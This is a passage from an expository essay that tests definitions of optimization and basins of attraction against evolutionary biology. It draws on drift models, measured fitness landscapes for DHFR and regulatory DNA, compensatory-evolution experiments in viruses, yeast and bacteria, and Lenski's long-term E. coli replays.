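For 10 breeding animals and a mutation rate of one in a million in each direction, the standard approximation gives a wait of about 1.2 million generations, most of it spent waiting for suitable mutations. In the long run, the herd spends about six times as long at all B as at all A. The wait is about 110 million generations for 100 animals and about 4 × 10³¹ for 1,000. Larger populations spend a greater share of their time at the higher peak in the long run, but are far less likely to reach it in any reasonable time.

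The same is true of traits. Lande calculated how long a population's average trait value takes to drift a given distance from its optimum. By that method, the average for a population of 50 birds in the wing example would take about 21,000 generations to drift 6 mm from the optimum in either direction, compared with 2,250 without selection. For 500 birds, it would take about 10²¹ generations with selection and 22,500 without. These are mean times, and the most likely time is much shorter, so if there are many isolated populations, a few may cross a valley early.

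Lande applied this to the idea that horses had to cross a fitness valley between browsing on leaves and grazing on grass. Even weak selection would normally have kept a single population of a few hundred or more breeding animals from crossing by drift. But Lande could not rule out that one of many isolated herds that large had crossed.

When a landscape has several peaks, the most visited states in the stationary distribution take over the role of attractors. Harper and Fryer (2018), in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations*, propose measuring the stability of each state by how unpredictable a population's path is, over all the random paths by which it can leave the state and return. A state is stable if the population usually returns by a few short paths. The result depends on population size, mutation rate and the strength of selection, so a peak in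 the same landscape can be stable for one population and unstable for another.

### Targets that are only probable

A definition that requires certainty gives strange results for these populations. A finite population in which any genotype can lead to any other will eventually reach every target, however bad, so it always meets the weaker requirement of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which is to reach the target. It can't meet the stronger requirement, which is to stay there for good, unless the target is the whole space.

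Definitions that reject any backward step have a similar problem. A small population often loses fitness, so it doesn't move steadily up a ranking of genotypes. It could satisfy such a definition only if the definition ranked probability distributions by free fitness.

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* is more flexible. The system has to move "predictably" toward the target, or tend to, and a tendency can have exceptions. McShea's persistence and plasticity are also matters of degree. Neither account specifies how reliable the tendency must be, so anyone applying it to a population has to choose a threshold.

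Whether a basin has a definite edge also depends on the time limit. For a herd of 1,000 near all A, the basin has such an edge over a thousand generations, but over 10³² generations the herd will probably cross it. Flint suggested judging a system only up to a set time to deal with systems that run out of energy, and this helps here as well.

For the birds, a testable claim might be that a population starting with any average between 70 and 90 mm will, after 3,000 generations, have an average within 0.5 mm of the optimum at least 95% of the time. In Lande's model, a population of 5,000 meets this standard, since its average is within that range about 99% of the time. The average of a population of 50 is within that range only about 20% of the time, though selection pulls it toward the same optimum just as strongly.

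## Measured fitness landscapes: counting peaks and their basins

Most of the fitness values in the examples so far were made up, but biologists can measure fitness for short stretches of DNA. They build thousands of versions of the stretch, put them into bacteria, and grow all the bacteria together. Sequencing the DNA before and after growth shows which versions became more common. If one version goes from 1 cell in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 while the original keeps a constant share, each starting cell with that version left, on average, four times as many descendants as each starting cell with the original.

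A computer then links versions that differ by one letter, finds the peaks, and traces every uphill path to each peak to map its adaptive basin. Researchers separately simulate many populations to find out whether those in a basin would usually reach its peak.

### Five mutations and 120 paths

An early map of this kind covered one *E. coli* gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) measured all 32 combinations of five mutations that together make the bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. Selection cannot follow the other 102 because four of the five mutations fail to increase resistance in some combinations.

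The original gene is still inside the basin despite these closed paths, since one open path is enough. The closed paths also make evolution easier to predict. Weinreich and colleagues found that many of the 18 open paths were very unlikely, and concluded that protein evolution may be largely reproducible.

The number of paths depends on what counts as a path. If populations may also undo mutations and redo them later, there are about 18 billion paths, but resistance increases at every step in only 27 of them. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, also allowed steps that leave resistance unchanged. This made many more paths available, but had much less effect on the chance that two populations would take the same one.

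### A rugged landscape with one large basin

In 2023, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues mapped a far larger landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine letters in the *E. coli* gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the bacterium needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions of the gene. They grew six mixed cultures of bacteria carrying these versions in trimethoprim for 14 hours and measured the fitness of 99.7% of the versions.

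The enzyme did not work in 93% of the gene versions. Papkou and colleagues excluded the broken versions that no single mutation could repair, leaving a connected landscape of 135,178 versions. It had 514 peaks, about as many as if fitness had been assigned at random. Of these, 408 were less fit than the original gene, and 74 were high peaks with at least 100 times the original gene's resistance.

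The adaptive basin of a low peak typically contained 28 versions, while that of a high peak typically contained 93,597, or 69% of the landscape. Any two high peaks shared about 90% of the versions in their basins, and nearly half of all versions had an uphill path to all 74 high peaks.

The team simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version. At every step, a population moved to a neighbouring version with a probability that depended on how much fitter the neighbour was. High peaks made up 14% of all peaks, but 76.5% of the populations ended on one. A more detailed simulation followed the individual bacteria in 2,600 populations, so that several mutations could compete at once. Of these populations, 73.1% reached a high peak, typically after about 5,000 generations.

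Most of the failures came from starting points with no realistic route to a high peak. When the team ran 1,000 populations from each of 1,000 starting versions, 21% of the versions never led to one. If the other 79% can, and 76.5% of all populations reach a high peak, then about 97% of the populations that start from those versions succeed. Whether a population reaches some high peak therefore depends mostly on where it starts, so the adaptive basin for that target behaves much like the basin of a ball in a valley.

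Evolution does not reliably reach one particular peak. Populations that started from the same version reached about 30 different high peaks on average, and only 36% of the populations reached the most common one. Two populations with the same starting point would therefore end on the same high peak at most about 36% of the time.

The ratio of basin size to target size can hide this difference. The shared basin contains about 104,000 versions and leads to 74 peaks, which gives a ratio of about 1,400, or ten halvings. A single high peak with a basin of 93,597 versions gives a ratio of more than sixteen halvings, although most populations in that basin end up somewhere else. The ratio is informative only if most of the basin leads to the target.

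The successful populations did share one feature, since all 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme. An observer who tracked only that position would see the populations converge, even though their full nine-letter sequences scatter.

The basin is also less impressive than its size suggests, because about 87% of the versions in the landscape have a broken enzyme. Bacteria with these versions survived the editing only because the team had given them a substitute gene, so few natural populations would start there. If we include the versions that the team set aside, the shared basin covers about 40% of all possible versions instead of 77%.

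### Regulatory DNA

The same laboratory, led by Andreas Wagner, has also mapped short stretches of DNA that control genes. A regulator protein attaches to such a stretch and blocks the gene next to it. The researchers placed a gene for a glowing protein next to each stretch, so stronger blocking made the cells dimmer. They then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced the DNA in each group.

*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024) applied this method to TetR, which controls resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) applied it to CRP, Fis and IHF, which each control many genes. For all four regulators, both papers varied eight letters and counted a peak as high if it blocked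 the gene more strongly than a natural binding site. The last column of the table gives the share of starting points from which at least one of 1,000 simulated populations reached a high peak.

| Landscape | Versions | Peaks | High peaks | Populations that reach a high peak | Starting points that can lead to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 135,178 | 514 | 74 | 76.5% | 79% |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 58 | 20% | 73% |
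| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 | 10% | 29% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 | 15% | 23% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 | 13% | 25% |

TetR and DHFR have similar figures in the last column, but they behave very differently. A population on the TetR landscape can reach a high peak from nearly three quarters of the starting points, but it does so only about 27% of the time from those points because many uphill paths lead to low peaks. A wide adaptive basin therefore doesn't guarantee a strong tendency to reach the target.

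For CRP, Fis and IHF, most starting points do not lead to a high peak. Selection still matters, because populations reached high peaks almost three times as often as they did when the researchers shuffled the measured values among the versions. But populations still missed the high peaks at least 85% of the time, so evolution hardly tends toward them. Populations of only 100 reached high peaks somewhat more often, 18% to 21% of the time, because drift sometimes carried them off a low peak.

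The peak counts for regulatory DNA are probably too high. Reliable measurements cover only 27% of the possible TetR sites, and a typical site has about 8 measured neighbours out of 24. A site can look like a peak because its fitter neighbours are missing. If fitness were random, a site would be fitter than all of 24 neighbours one time in 25, but fitter than all of 8 neighbours one time in 9. The observed share of peaks, 12%, is close to one in 9. Shuffled landscapes with the same gaps are a fairer comparison. They had 2,721 peaks on average, more than the real landscape, which is therefore somewhat smoother than a random one.

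These experiments also measured regulation rather than fitness. Stronger blocking always counts as better in the simulations, but a real bacterium that blocks its resistance genes too tightly may respond too slowly when the antibiotic arrives.

### Why many peaks need not mean a poor outcome

Wright's worry about populations getting stuck on low peaks does not always apply, partly because a sequence must be quite fit to beat all its neighbours. Each sequence of 20 nucleotides has 60 neighbours that differ from it at one position. If every sequence has a random fitness between 0 and 1, about one in 61 is a peak, which makes about 18 billion peaks. A formula in the review by Srivastava and colleagues gives their average fitness as 61/62, or about 0.98, so a population stuck on a random peak in this landscape loses very little on average.

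The result depends on how fitness is distributed. If most variants barely function, as with DHFR, a variant can be fitter than all its neighbours and still have low fitness.

Higher peaks also tend to have larger basins, because a population can climb to them from a wider range of fitness levels. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* reports that, in simulated evolution on landscapes where many genotypes produce the same trait, populations end on low peaks less often than they would if every peak were equally likely to be the endpoint.

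A peak can have a large basin and still be an unlikely endpoint. Srivastava and colleagues report that in random landscapes built from long DNA sequences, the average peak can be reached from about 53% of all genotypes. But these landscapes have billions of peaks, so the chance of ending on any particular one is tiny. Li and Zhang (2025) note in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks* that a population is unlikely to reach the single highest peak because it will probably get trapped on another one first. Srivastava and colleagues cite Li and Zhang's finding that higher peaks generally have larger basins, but that this alone does not make them easy to reach.

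The number of peaks is not a reliable guide to whether uphill paths cross a landscape. In one family of models, each gene interacts with only a few others, so there are relatively few peaks. But some pairs of genes block uphill paths regardless of the rest of the genome, and when there are many genes, almost no uphill path crosses the landscape. In another family, fitness tends to rise toward one genotype, with random variation added. There may be many peaks, but that genotype usually remains accessible.

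Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose measuring where populations end up. Their "navigational ruggedness" is

1 − Σ (chance of reaching a peak) × (its fitness as a share of the highest peak's fitness),

where the sum runs over all peaks. Suppose that a landscape has 90 peaks at 20% of the maximum and 10 peaks at 95%, and that nine populations in ten reach one of the better ones. The average peak is at only 27.5% of the maximum, but the average population ends at 87.5%, so navigational ruggedness is just 0.125. The measure summarizes how well populations do on average. It does not indicate whether they end up in the same place.

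### Peaks that are too far away

Even on a landscape with a single peak, a population can fail to reach it if the uphill path is long enough. Suppose that three genes each have a variant 0 and a variant 1, and that fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. The other three genotypes are less fit than all of these. The peak, 110, is only two mutations away from 000, but the uphill path takes four because the third gene has to change to 1 and later back to 0. The longest paths of this kind roughly double in length with every added gene, reaching 50 steps with seven genes and 98 with eight.

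In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that a population can take extremely long to reach a fitness peak, even on a landscape with only one peak and no two mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together. On some of these landscapes, a population that always moves to the fittest genotype one mutation away needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with 120 genes in which reaching the peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang, even if a new mutation took over the population every second.

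Every genotype in such a landscape lies in the peak's basin, so a disturbed population would still be in it. Selection also raises fitness at every step. But the population does not reach the peak in any realistic time, so it would be odd to say that the population tends to evolve toward the peak. Flint's definition would need an added time limit, as it would for populations that cross valleys by drift. The alternative definition, in which an optimizer keeps moving up a ranking of states, fits this population well. Kaznatcheev likewise treats the long climb as a source of open-ended evolution.

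Nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature, or whether they are common. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the models greatly simplify evolution. The measured landscapes show no sign of enormous detours. Simulated populations that reached high peaks took about six steps for DHFR and TetR and about three for the other regulators. But eight or nine letters leave little room for the kind of path Kaznatcheev described, so these short climbs are weak evidence about whole genomes.

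### From nine letters to a living population

Each version of the nine-letter DHFR stretch has 27 neighbours, whereas the whole *E. coli* genome has about 14 million possible single-letter changes. A peak within the stretch may therefore not be a peak for the bacterium, because a mutation elsewhere could still raise its fitness. Extra sites can open a way around a valley, but they can also add uphill paths that end on lower peaks. In one set of models that Srivastava and colleagues describe, allowing more variants at each site created more uphill paths to the highest peak but reduced the share of all uphill paths that led there.

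Each map also applies to only one environment. *Higher-order epistasis drives evolutionary unpredictability toward novel antibiotic resistance* describes 55,296 versions of the antibiotic-destroying enzyme TEM-1. Mutations interacted weakly under ampicillin, which the enzyme already breaks down, and few versions did better than the original. Under aztreonam, a drug new to the enzyme, the same versions formed a rugged landscape. For a related enzyme, *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that evolution could reach the highest resistance only when two antibiotics were both present.

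Populations that seem equally successful under one drug could also differ in fitness under another. Papkou and colleagues note that some of the mutations found on their high peaks confer resistance to a modified form of trimethoprim, but at least one does not. After a switch to this drug, populations on different peaks would differ in fitness and might evolve in different directions, even if they had shared a basin under the old drug.

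The bacteria in these experiments grew for hours, long enough to measure the fitness of each version. A computer then simulated populations climbing the landscapes over thousands of generations of mutation and selection.

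## Laboratory populations pushed off course

Biologists can also look for a basin by damaging a living population and checking whether it evolves back. But a population may regain its old growth rate without regaining its old shape or genes, so the result depends on what the experimenters measure.

### Viruses at different population sizes

In 1999, Burch and Chao founded several populations of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, from a clone that had picked up harmful mutations. At every transfer to fresh bacteria, they let through a fixed number of viruses, from 10 to 10,000 depending on the population. According to Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*, populations restarted from few viruses gained fitness in small steps, while those restarted from many gained it faster, through mutations with large benefits. Such mutations are rare,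 so a small population seldom contains one.

All of these populations started with low fitness. A rise from a low start shows that selection is working, but not that fitness is converging on a particular level. Showing that would also require populations to approach the level from above.

In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) studied φX174, another virus that infects bacteria. They started some populations from a fit clone and others from clones whose fitness they had deliberately reduced. At each of 90 transfers, over about 450 generations, they founded the next round with only 3, 10, 30 or 100 randomly chosen viruses. They used a chemical to keep the mutation rate high.

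All six populations that started fit and had bottlenecks of 3 or 10 lost fitness. Of the four that started unfit at these sizes, one gained fitness, two hardly changed and one declined slightly. With bottlenecks of 30 or 100, five of six populations ended fitter than the fit clone. The team then ran three copies of the fittest population at a bottleneck of 250 for 55 more transfers, and none changed significantly in fitness. Each population size therefore seems to have its own fitness level, though the evidence that small, unfit populations rise to that level comes mainly from one population. The populations shared no more mutations than expected by chance, so their genomes did not converge.

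Goyal's balance predicts these levels if helpful mutations become more common as a genome deteriorates. Silander and colleagues checked whether they do by comparing parents with their mutated offspring in fit and unfit populations, whose fitness differed about 300-fold. They estimated that none of the mutations were helpful in the fit populations and 16% were in the unfit ones. In their simulations, a population with a bottleneck of 3 needs about 18% of its mutations to be helpful for its fitness to hold steady.

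If narrow bottlenecks lower a population's fitness, removing them should let it recover. *Rapid fitness recovery in mutationally degraded lines of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a test of this in worm lines that researchers had bred from a single individual in every generation. In large, competing populations, some lines regained all their lost fitness and others only part of it. Estes, Phillips and Denver (2011) followed four such lines and found that replicates of the same line only sometimes evolved in similar ways. Bull (2003) let the virus T7 recover after single-virus bottlenecks had caused many mutations to accumulate in its genome. The virus regained some of its fitness, but only two of the mutations during recovery restored an original DNA letter.

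### Yeast without a gene

Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, took 187 yeast strains that each lacked a different gene and grew slowly as a result. They kept four populations of each strain for about 400 generations, alongside 22 populations of ordinary yeast.

The growth rates of the damaged strains rose by 23% on average, compared with 5% for ordinary yeast. With those gains, a strain that started at 80% of the normal growth rate would reach 98%, while ordinary yeast would reach 105%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to about 7. Szamecz and colleagues counted a strain as compensated if at least one of its four populations improved disproportionately compared with ordinary yeast. 68% of the strains met this standard, though not all of them recovered fully.

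The populations recovered in different ways. Two populations missing the same gene shared, on average, only 5.3% of their mutated genes. Populations missing different genes shared far fewer, 0.1%, so the missing gene influenced which genes mutated during recovery. Most of the gene activity disrupted by the deletions stayed abnormal. In the eight strains examined, deleting the gene had changed the activity of between 81 and 588 others, and typically only 10% to 30% of these moved significantly back toward normal.

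The team also put the missing gene back into four evolved populations of one strain. Three of them then did worse than ordinary yeast, because the mutations they had accumulated while adapting to life without the gene were harmful overall once it was present.

Such recoveries may not all be repairs. *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* describes a closer study of two deletion strains, in which the missing gene's known interactions had little influence on how the yeast evolved. Some of the improvement may therefore be general adaptation to the laboratory. The cause of the improvement matters less for identifying a basin of attraction than whether the damaged populations catch up with the undamaged ones.

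A population that has recovered may still respond differently to the next disturbance. In *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026) disrupted genes throughout the genome of yeast that had compensated for a defect in cell polarity, the process by which a cell organizes itself along a direction. The yeast's tolerance of these disruptions had changed across the whole genome, including for genes with no clear connection to polarity. Similarly, when Szamecz and colleagues moved their evolved yeast to 14 other environments, populations that lacked the same gene differed more in fitness than they had in the environment where they evolved.

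### Bacteria that regain their flagella

Replicate populations sometimes evolve the same repair. In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, Taylor, Mulley and Dills (2015) studied soil bacteria that could not move. The bacteria still had the genes for building flagella, the rotating tails they swim with, but the team had deleted fleQ, the gene that switches those genes on. Under strong selection for movement, the bacteria consistently regained flagella within 96 hours.

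They did so in two steps. The first mutation greatly increased the activity of NtrC, a protein that normally regulates nitrogen uptake and is related to the missing switch. Enough NtrC was then active to turn on the flagellar genes too, but the cell could no longer manage its nitrogen properly. A second mutation, in NtrC itself, directed it away from the nitrogen genes and toward the flagellar ones.

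The replicates agreed with each other, but they did not return to the original genotype, which still had fleQ. Other repairs were also possible. *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes* reports that bacteria without NtrC could regain movement by using a different regulator. One route can also be more common than others because its mutations occur more often. *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built* traces the repeatability of evolution in related experiments to a spot in the DNA that mutates unusually often, and shows that silent changes, which leave the protein the same, can create or remove such a spot.

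### A cell with about half its genes

The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* lost far more fitness when researchers cut its genome from 901 genes to 493, leaving little beyond what it needs to live. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) found that the cut reduced fitness by 53%, so the reduced strain doubled about 47 times for every 100 doublings of the original. They then grew four populations of each strain for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations.

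By the end, the minimal cell's average fitness was 0.998 of the original strain's starting fitness. Each population had more than ten million cells, so every letter of the genome would have mutated over 250 times, and the supply of mutations did not limit adaptation. The two strains adapted mostly through changes in different genes, even among the genes they shared.

The minimal cell recovered to its ancestor's fitness, a level that Moger-Reischer and colleagues could specify beforehand, but that level is a poor candidate for an attractor. The original strain also became fitter during the experiment, and nothing suggests that the minimal cell would have stopped there.

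The minimal cell did not regain its original size. Removing the genes had reduced its diameter from 439 to 305 nanometres, and it stayed about that size while the original strain's diameter increased to 811. One mutation that benefited both strains made the original cell 25% wider and the minimal cell 19% narrower. Selection on fitness can therefore push the same trait in opposite directions, depending on the rest of the genome.

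### Recoveries that stop short

Some populations do not regain their old fitness even after long periods of selection. Rokyta, Molineux and Bull (2002) deleted the virus T7's gene for ligase, an enzyme that joins pieces of DNA, and grew the virus on bacteria that were also short of ligase. The virus regained much of its fitness but remained less fit than the intact virus.

Another T7 virus had all its essential parts but in the wrong order. According to *Evolutionarily Stable Attenuation by Genome Rearrangement in a Virus*, it could double 33.8 times an hour after 200 generations of adaptation and 35.5 times after 2,000. Ordinary T7 can double 43 times an hour, so it leaves more than 100 times as many descendants in that time as the rearranged virus does even after 2,000 generations.

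The rearranged virus may be stuck on a lower fitness peak, or its fitness may still be rising. At the pace of the last 1,800 generations, it would need about 8,000 more to catch up, and its progress had already slowed. This kind of failure to recover is useful to vaccine makers, who want weakened viruses to stay weak.

Burch and Chao found better evidence for separate peaks in a later experiment with φ6. Two populations that descended from the same virus repeatedly evolved toward different maximum fitnesses. One of the final populations was less fit on average than the clone it started from. Wells, in *Can't get there from here*, takes this as a sign that the clone was already at a local peak.

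### Replacing a lost partner

Removing one type of organism from a community tests a different target, the set of types that live together. In one population of a long-running *E. coli* experiment, the bacteria split into two types, L and S, after about 6,500 generations. L grows faster on glucose, while S feeds on acetate that L releases and survives better once the glucose is gone. Each type has an advantage when it is rare, so they coexist.

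In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023) grew S without L for about 60 generations. A new type that formed large colonies, as L does, appeared in 2 of 12 cultures. In repeats with S bacteria from generations 17,000 and 40,000, it appeared in none of the 48 cultures. In a richer broth, however, it appeared within three days in nearly all cultures from all three periods.

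The broth favoured the new type, so this result shows that S can easily produce it, but not that it would return in the old environment. Ascensao and colleagues also mixed the new type with S in the original medium. The new type did better when it was rare, and many of its clones seemed able to coexist with S. It could not invade a community that already contained both L and S, so it apparently needed the niche that L had left empty.

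The new type from generation 6,500 filled this gap. It gained mainly after the glucose ran out, when S used to have the advantage, whereas L gains on S while glucose is plentiful. If the target is two coexisting types, the community can return to it, though at most 2 of the 60 cultures did so in the original medium, and none met the stricter target of restoring the original pair.

### Fruit flies in their old environment

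An experimenter can also move a population away from its target by changing its environment for many generations, and then change the environment back. The old target applies again, but the population starts far from it.

For 100 generations or more, Teotónio and Rose selected some fruit fly populations for surviving starvation and others for reproducing early, midway or late in life. They then returned them all to ancestral conditions for 50 generations. *History matters* (Wells 2000) reports that some traits returned completely, some did not change significantly, and others moved back quickly at first and then stalled. A shortage of genetic variation does not seem to explain the failures to return fully, because crosses between the populations showed similar patterns. How strongly selection pulled a population back seems to have depended on the traits it had evolved.

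In *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation*, Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues (2009) also examined the flies' DNA. After 50 generations, the flies were as well adapted to the old conditions as their ancestors had been, but the gene frequencies measured on one chromosome had only partly returned to ancestral levels.

Fifty generations may have been too few. In another set of fruit flies, researchers had postponed reproduction until a generation lasted 70 days. In 2008, they returned five populations descended from these flies to the ancestral 14-day cycle. According to *Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense*, the traits and genomes of these populations rapidly became similar to those of five populations that had stayed on the short cycle. *Effects of evolutionary history on genome wide and phenotypic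 convergence in Drosophila* likewise found only small differences between populations with different histories of intense selection once they had lived under the same conditions. It adds that this requires a long enough experiment and flies that are not inbred.

### Why fitness returns more reliably than genotype

In most of these experiments, fitness recovered at least partly, but the original genotype usually did not return, mainly because there are more ways to compensate for damage than to undo it. Suppose 50 different mutations would repair a defect equally well, and only one of them restores the original DNA. If all 50 are equally likely, a population has a 2% chance of restoring the original first, and two populations have a 2% chance of acquiring the same repair first. Once one repair has spread, the others may no longer help.

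*Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* reports an experiment on a single enzyme. Researchers had evolved it to break down a different kind of molecule, which took 26 mutations, and then selected for its original function. The function returned, but only 5 of the 26 mutations reversed, and 9 new ones appeared. The enzyme ended up 28 amino acids away from the original, further than it had been before the reverse selection.

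The deletion experiments are also a somewhat unfair basis for comparing the recovery of fitness with the recovery of genotype, because no small mutation can recreate a missing gene and the populations could not return to their old genotype. The flies could return more easily because many of the old gene variants were still present in the population, and selection only had to make them common again.

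A sensible target for populations that have lost a gene is therefore a range of fitness in a stated environment, or a function such as swimming when survival depends on it. Many genotypes can meet this target, but the T7 viruses still failed to reach it. The range should depend on population size, because the φX174 populations with narrow bottlenecks moved away from their ancestor's fitness. Gene frequencies can also be a reasonable target for a large sexual population that still has its old variants.

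### Damage that a population can survive

The success rates in these experiments depend on which disturbances the researchers chose. Szamecz and colleagues picked yeast strains that grew at least 10% more slowly than normal but could still grow. Gene deletions that kill yeast outright leave no population to evolve, so they do not count against the 68%. The minimal cell was also chosen to be able to grow. *Trimming the genomic fat* reports that the first design did not produce a living cell, so the researchers had to keep some genes that cells can survive without but need in order to grow well. Moger-Reischer and colleagues used a version with 19 further genes added back to make it easier to grow.

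Among the yeast strains that survived, those with more severe damage were more likely to compensate for it. Szamecz and colleagues suggest that more mutations are helpful when a population is far from its peak, and that 400 generations may be too short for mutations with small benefits to spread. The trend ends at the edge of the basin, where damage becomes fatal, and an experiment that excludes fatal damage can't locate that edge.

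The researchers also protected damaged populations from competition. If they had mixed equal numbers of minimal and original cells, and the original cells had multiplied a hundredfold each day, the minimal cells would have multiplied only about ninefold. After five days, original cells would have outnumbered minimal ones by 200,000 to one. The mixed population would have regained its original fitness and genotype within a week, because the minimal cells would have died out long before they could evolve a repair.

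## Laboratory replays: what repeats and what depends on history

Biologists can also look for a basin without damaging anything first, by letting populations evolve several times and comparing where they end up. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed this as a thought experiment in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding "life's tape" to some point in the past, playing it again, and seeing whether the result resembled the original. His example was the Cambrian seas, whose strange animals left fossils in the Burgess Shale. Most of those forms died out, but *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates, did not. Gould suspected that the survivors had been lucky, so another run might produce no vertebrates, and so no humans.

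### Two meanings of contingency

Gould called this dependence on the details of history "contingency" but never formally defined the term. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, finds two meanings in Gould's writing. One is unpredictability, meaning that indistinguishable populations in indistinguishable environments can still end up different. The other is causal dependence, meaning that where a lineage ends up depends on what its ancestors were like. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small pelvic bones that selection has not removed. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position does not show where it started.

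Causal dependence and unpredictability count against different parts of the claim that a population, like the marble, is in a basin of attraction. Causal dependence counts against the width of the basin, because some ancestors lead elsewhere. Unpredictability counts against the tendency to reach the target, because even a single starting point does not lead there reliably. A ball in a landscape with two valleys shows causal dependence without unpredictability. Populations that ended on either of two peaks with equal probability, whatever their ancestors were like, would show unpredictability without causal dependence.

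Gould sometimes described replaying life from an identical starting point and sometimes after a slight change to an early event. In a later essay, also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty prefers the identical start, because deliberately altering an event leaves out how such differences arise. In evolving populations, they arise largely through mutation. Two identical populations soon acquire different mutations, which can change the effects of later ones. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, therefore treat Gould's two meanings as aspects of one property, path dependence.

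Dependence on history requires epistasis, as *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains. If three mutations each raise fitness by 10% regardless of the others, their order does not matter and every large population will eventually have all three. But if two of them are harmful in combination, whichever spreads first prevents the other from spreading.

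### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli*, each from a single cell of the same strain. (The L and S types described earlier evolved in one of them.) Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment has passed 82,000 generations.

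The twelve populations have changed in similar ways. All became much fitter than their ancestor and evolved larger cells. According to *Repeatability of Evolution*, a page on the experiment's website, all twelve acquired lasting mutations in the same three genes, though the exact mutations differed in almost every case. If each population had changed 50 of its roughly 4,000 genes at random, the odds of even one gene changing in all twelve would be about 6 in 10²⁰. *The landscape of transcriptional and translational changes* (Favate, Liang and colleagues, 2022) also reports very similar patterns of gene activity across the populations after 50,000 generations, even though they shared few mutations.

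The resemblance is weaker in environments where the bacteria did not evolve. After 2,000 generations of adapting to glucose, fitness varied at least ten times as much between populations on maltose as on glucose, even though maltose is a sugar made of two joined glucose molecules. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose. The same mutations made them resistant to lambda, a virus to which they had never been exposed.

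Not every useful mutation recurs. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation* (Stanek, Cooper and Lenski, 2009) describes one that raises fitness by about 5% when it is added to the ancestor. It spread through one population within 1,500 generations, but none of the other eleven populations had a mutation in that region even after 20,000. Stanek and colleagues suggest that the others had acquired different mutations that made this one unimportant.

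Whether there is a level of fitness on which the populations are converging is a separate question. After 10,000 generations, fitness and cell size had hardly changed for 5,000 generations, and it looked as if the populations had settled near peaks of different heights. They had not. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 new competitions and compared two curves for the first 60,000 generations. One curve levels off at a ceiling. The other, a power law, has the form

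fitness = (1 + bt)^a,

where t is the number of generations and a and b are constants. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.005, for illustration, fitness would be 1.48 times the ancestor's after 10,000 generations, 1.74 times after 50,000 and 2.34 times after a million. It rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. The power law fitted the data better.

If that curve continued indefinitely, no particular fitness level could be an attractor, because the populations would pass through every level. The definition in which an optimizer keeps moving up a ranking of states would then fit them better than the one that requires a target set. A threshold such as "at least 1.4 times the ancestor's fitness" could still serve as a target if someone named it beforehand. But all twelve populations had the same ancestor, so their agreement does not show how wide the basin is, and neither does that of the flightless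 rails on Aldabra.

The genomes show even less sign of settling. *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations* (Good, McDonald et al., 2017) found that beneficial variants competed throughout the experiment and that, in most populations, separate lineages came to coexist for long periods. The genes under the strongest selection changed over time, partly because earlier mutations altered the benefit of later ones. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce et al., 2024) measured how disrupting each gene with an insertion affects fitness. Highly beneficial disruptions became much scarcer over 50,000 generations, while the share of harmful ones hardly changed. The effects measured in the ancestor and the length of each gene helped predict which genes would drive adaptation.

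### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Testing the width of a basin requires populations with different ancestors. In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History* (1995), Travisano, Mongold and colleagues took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose.

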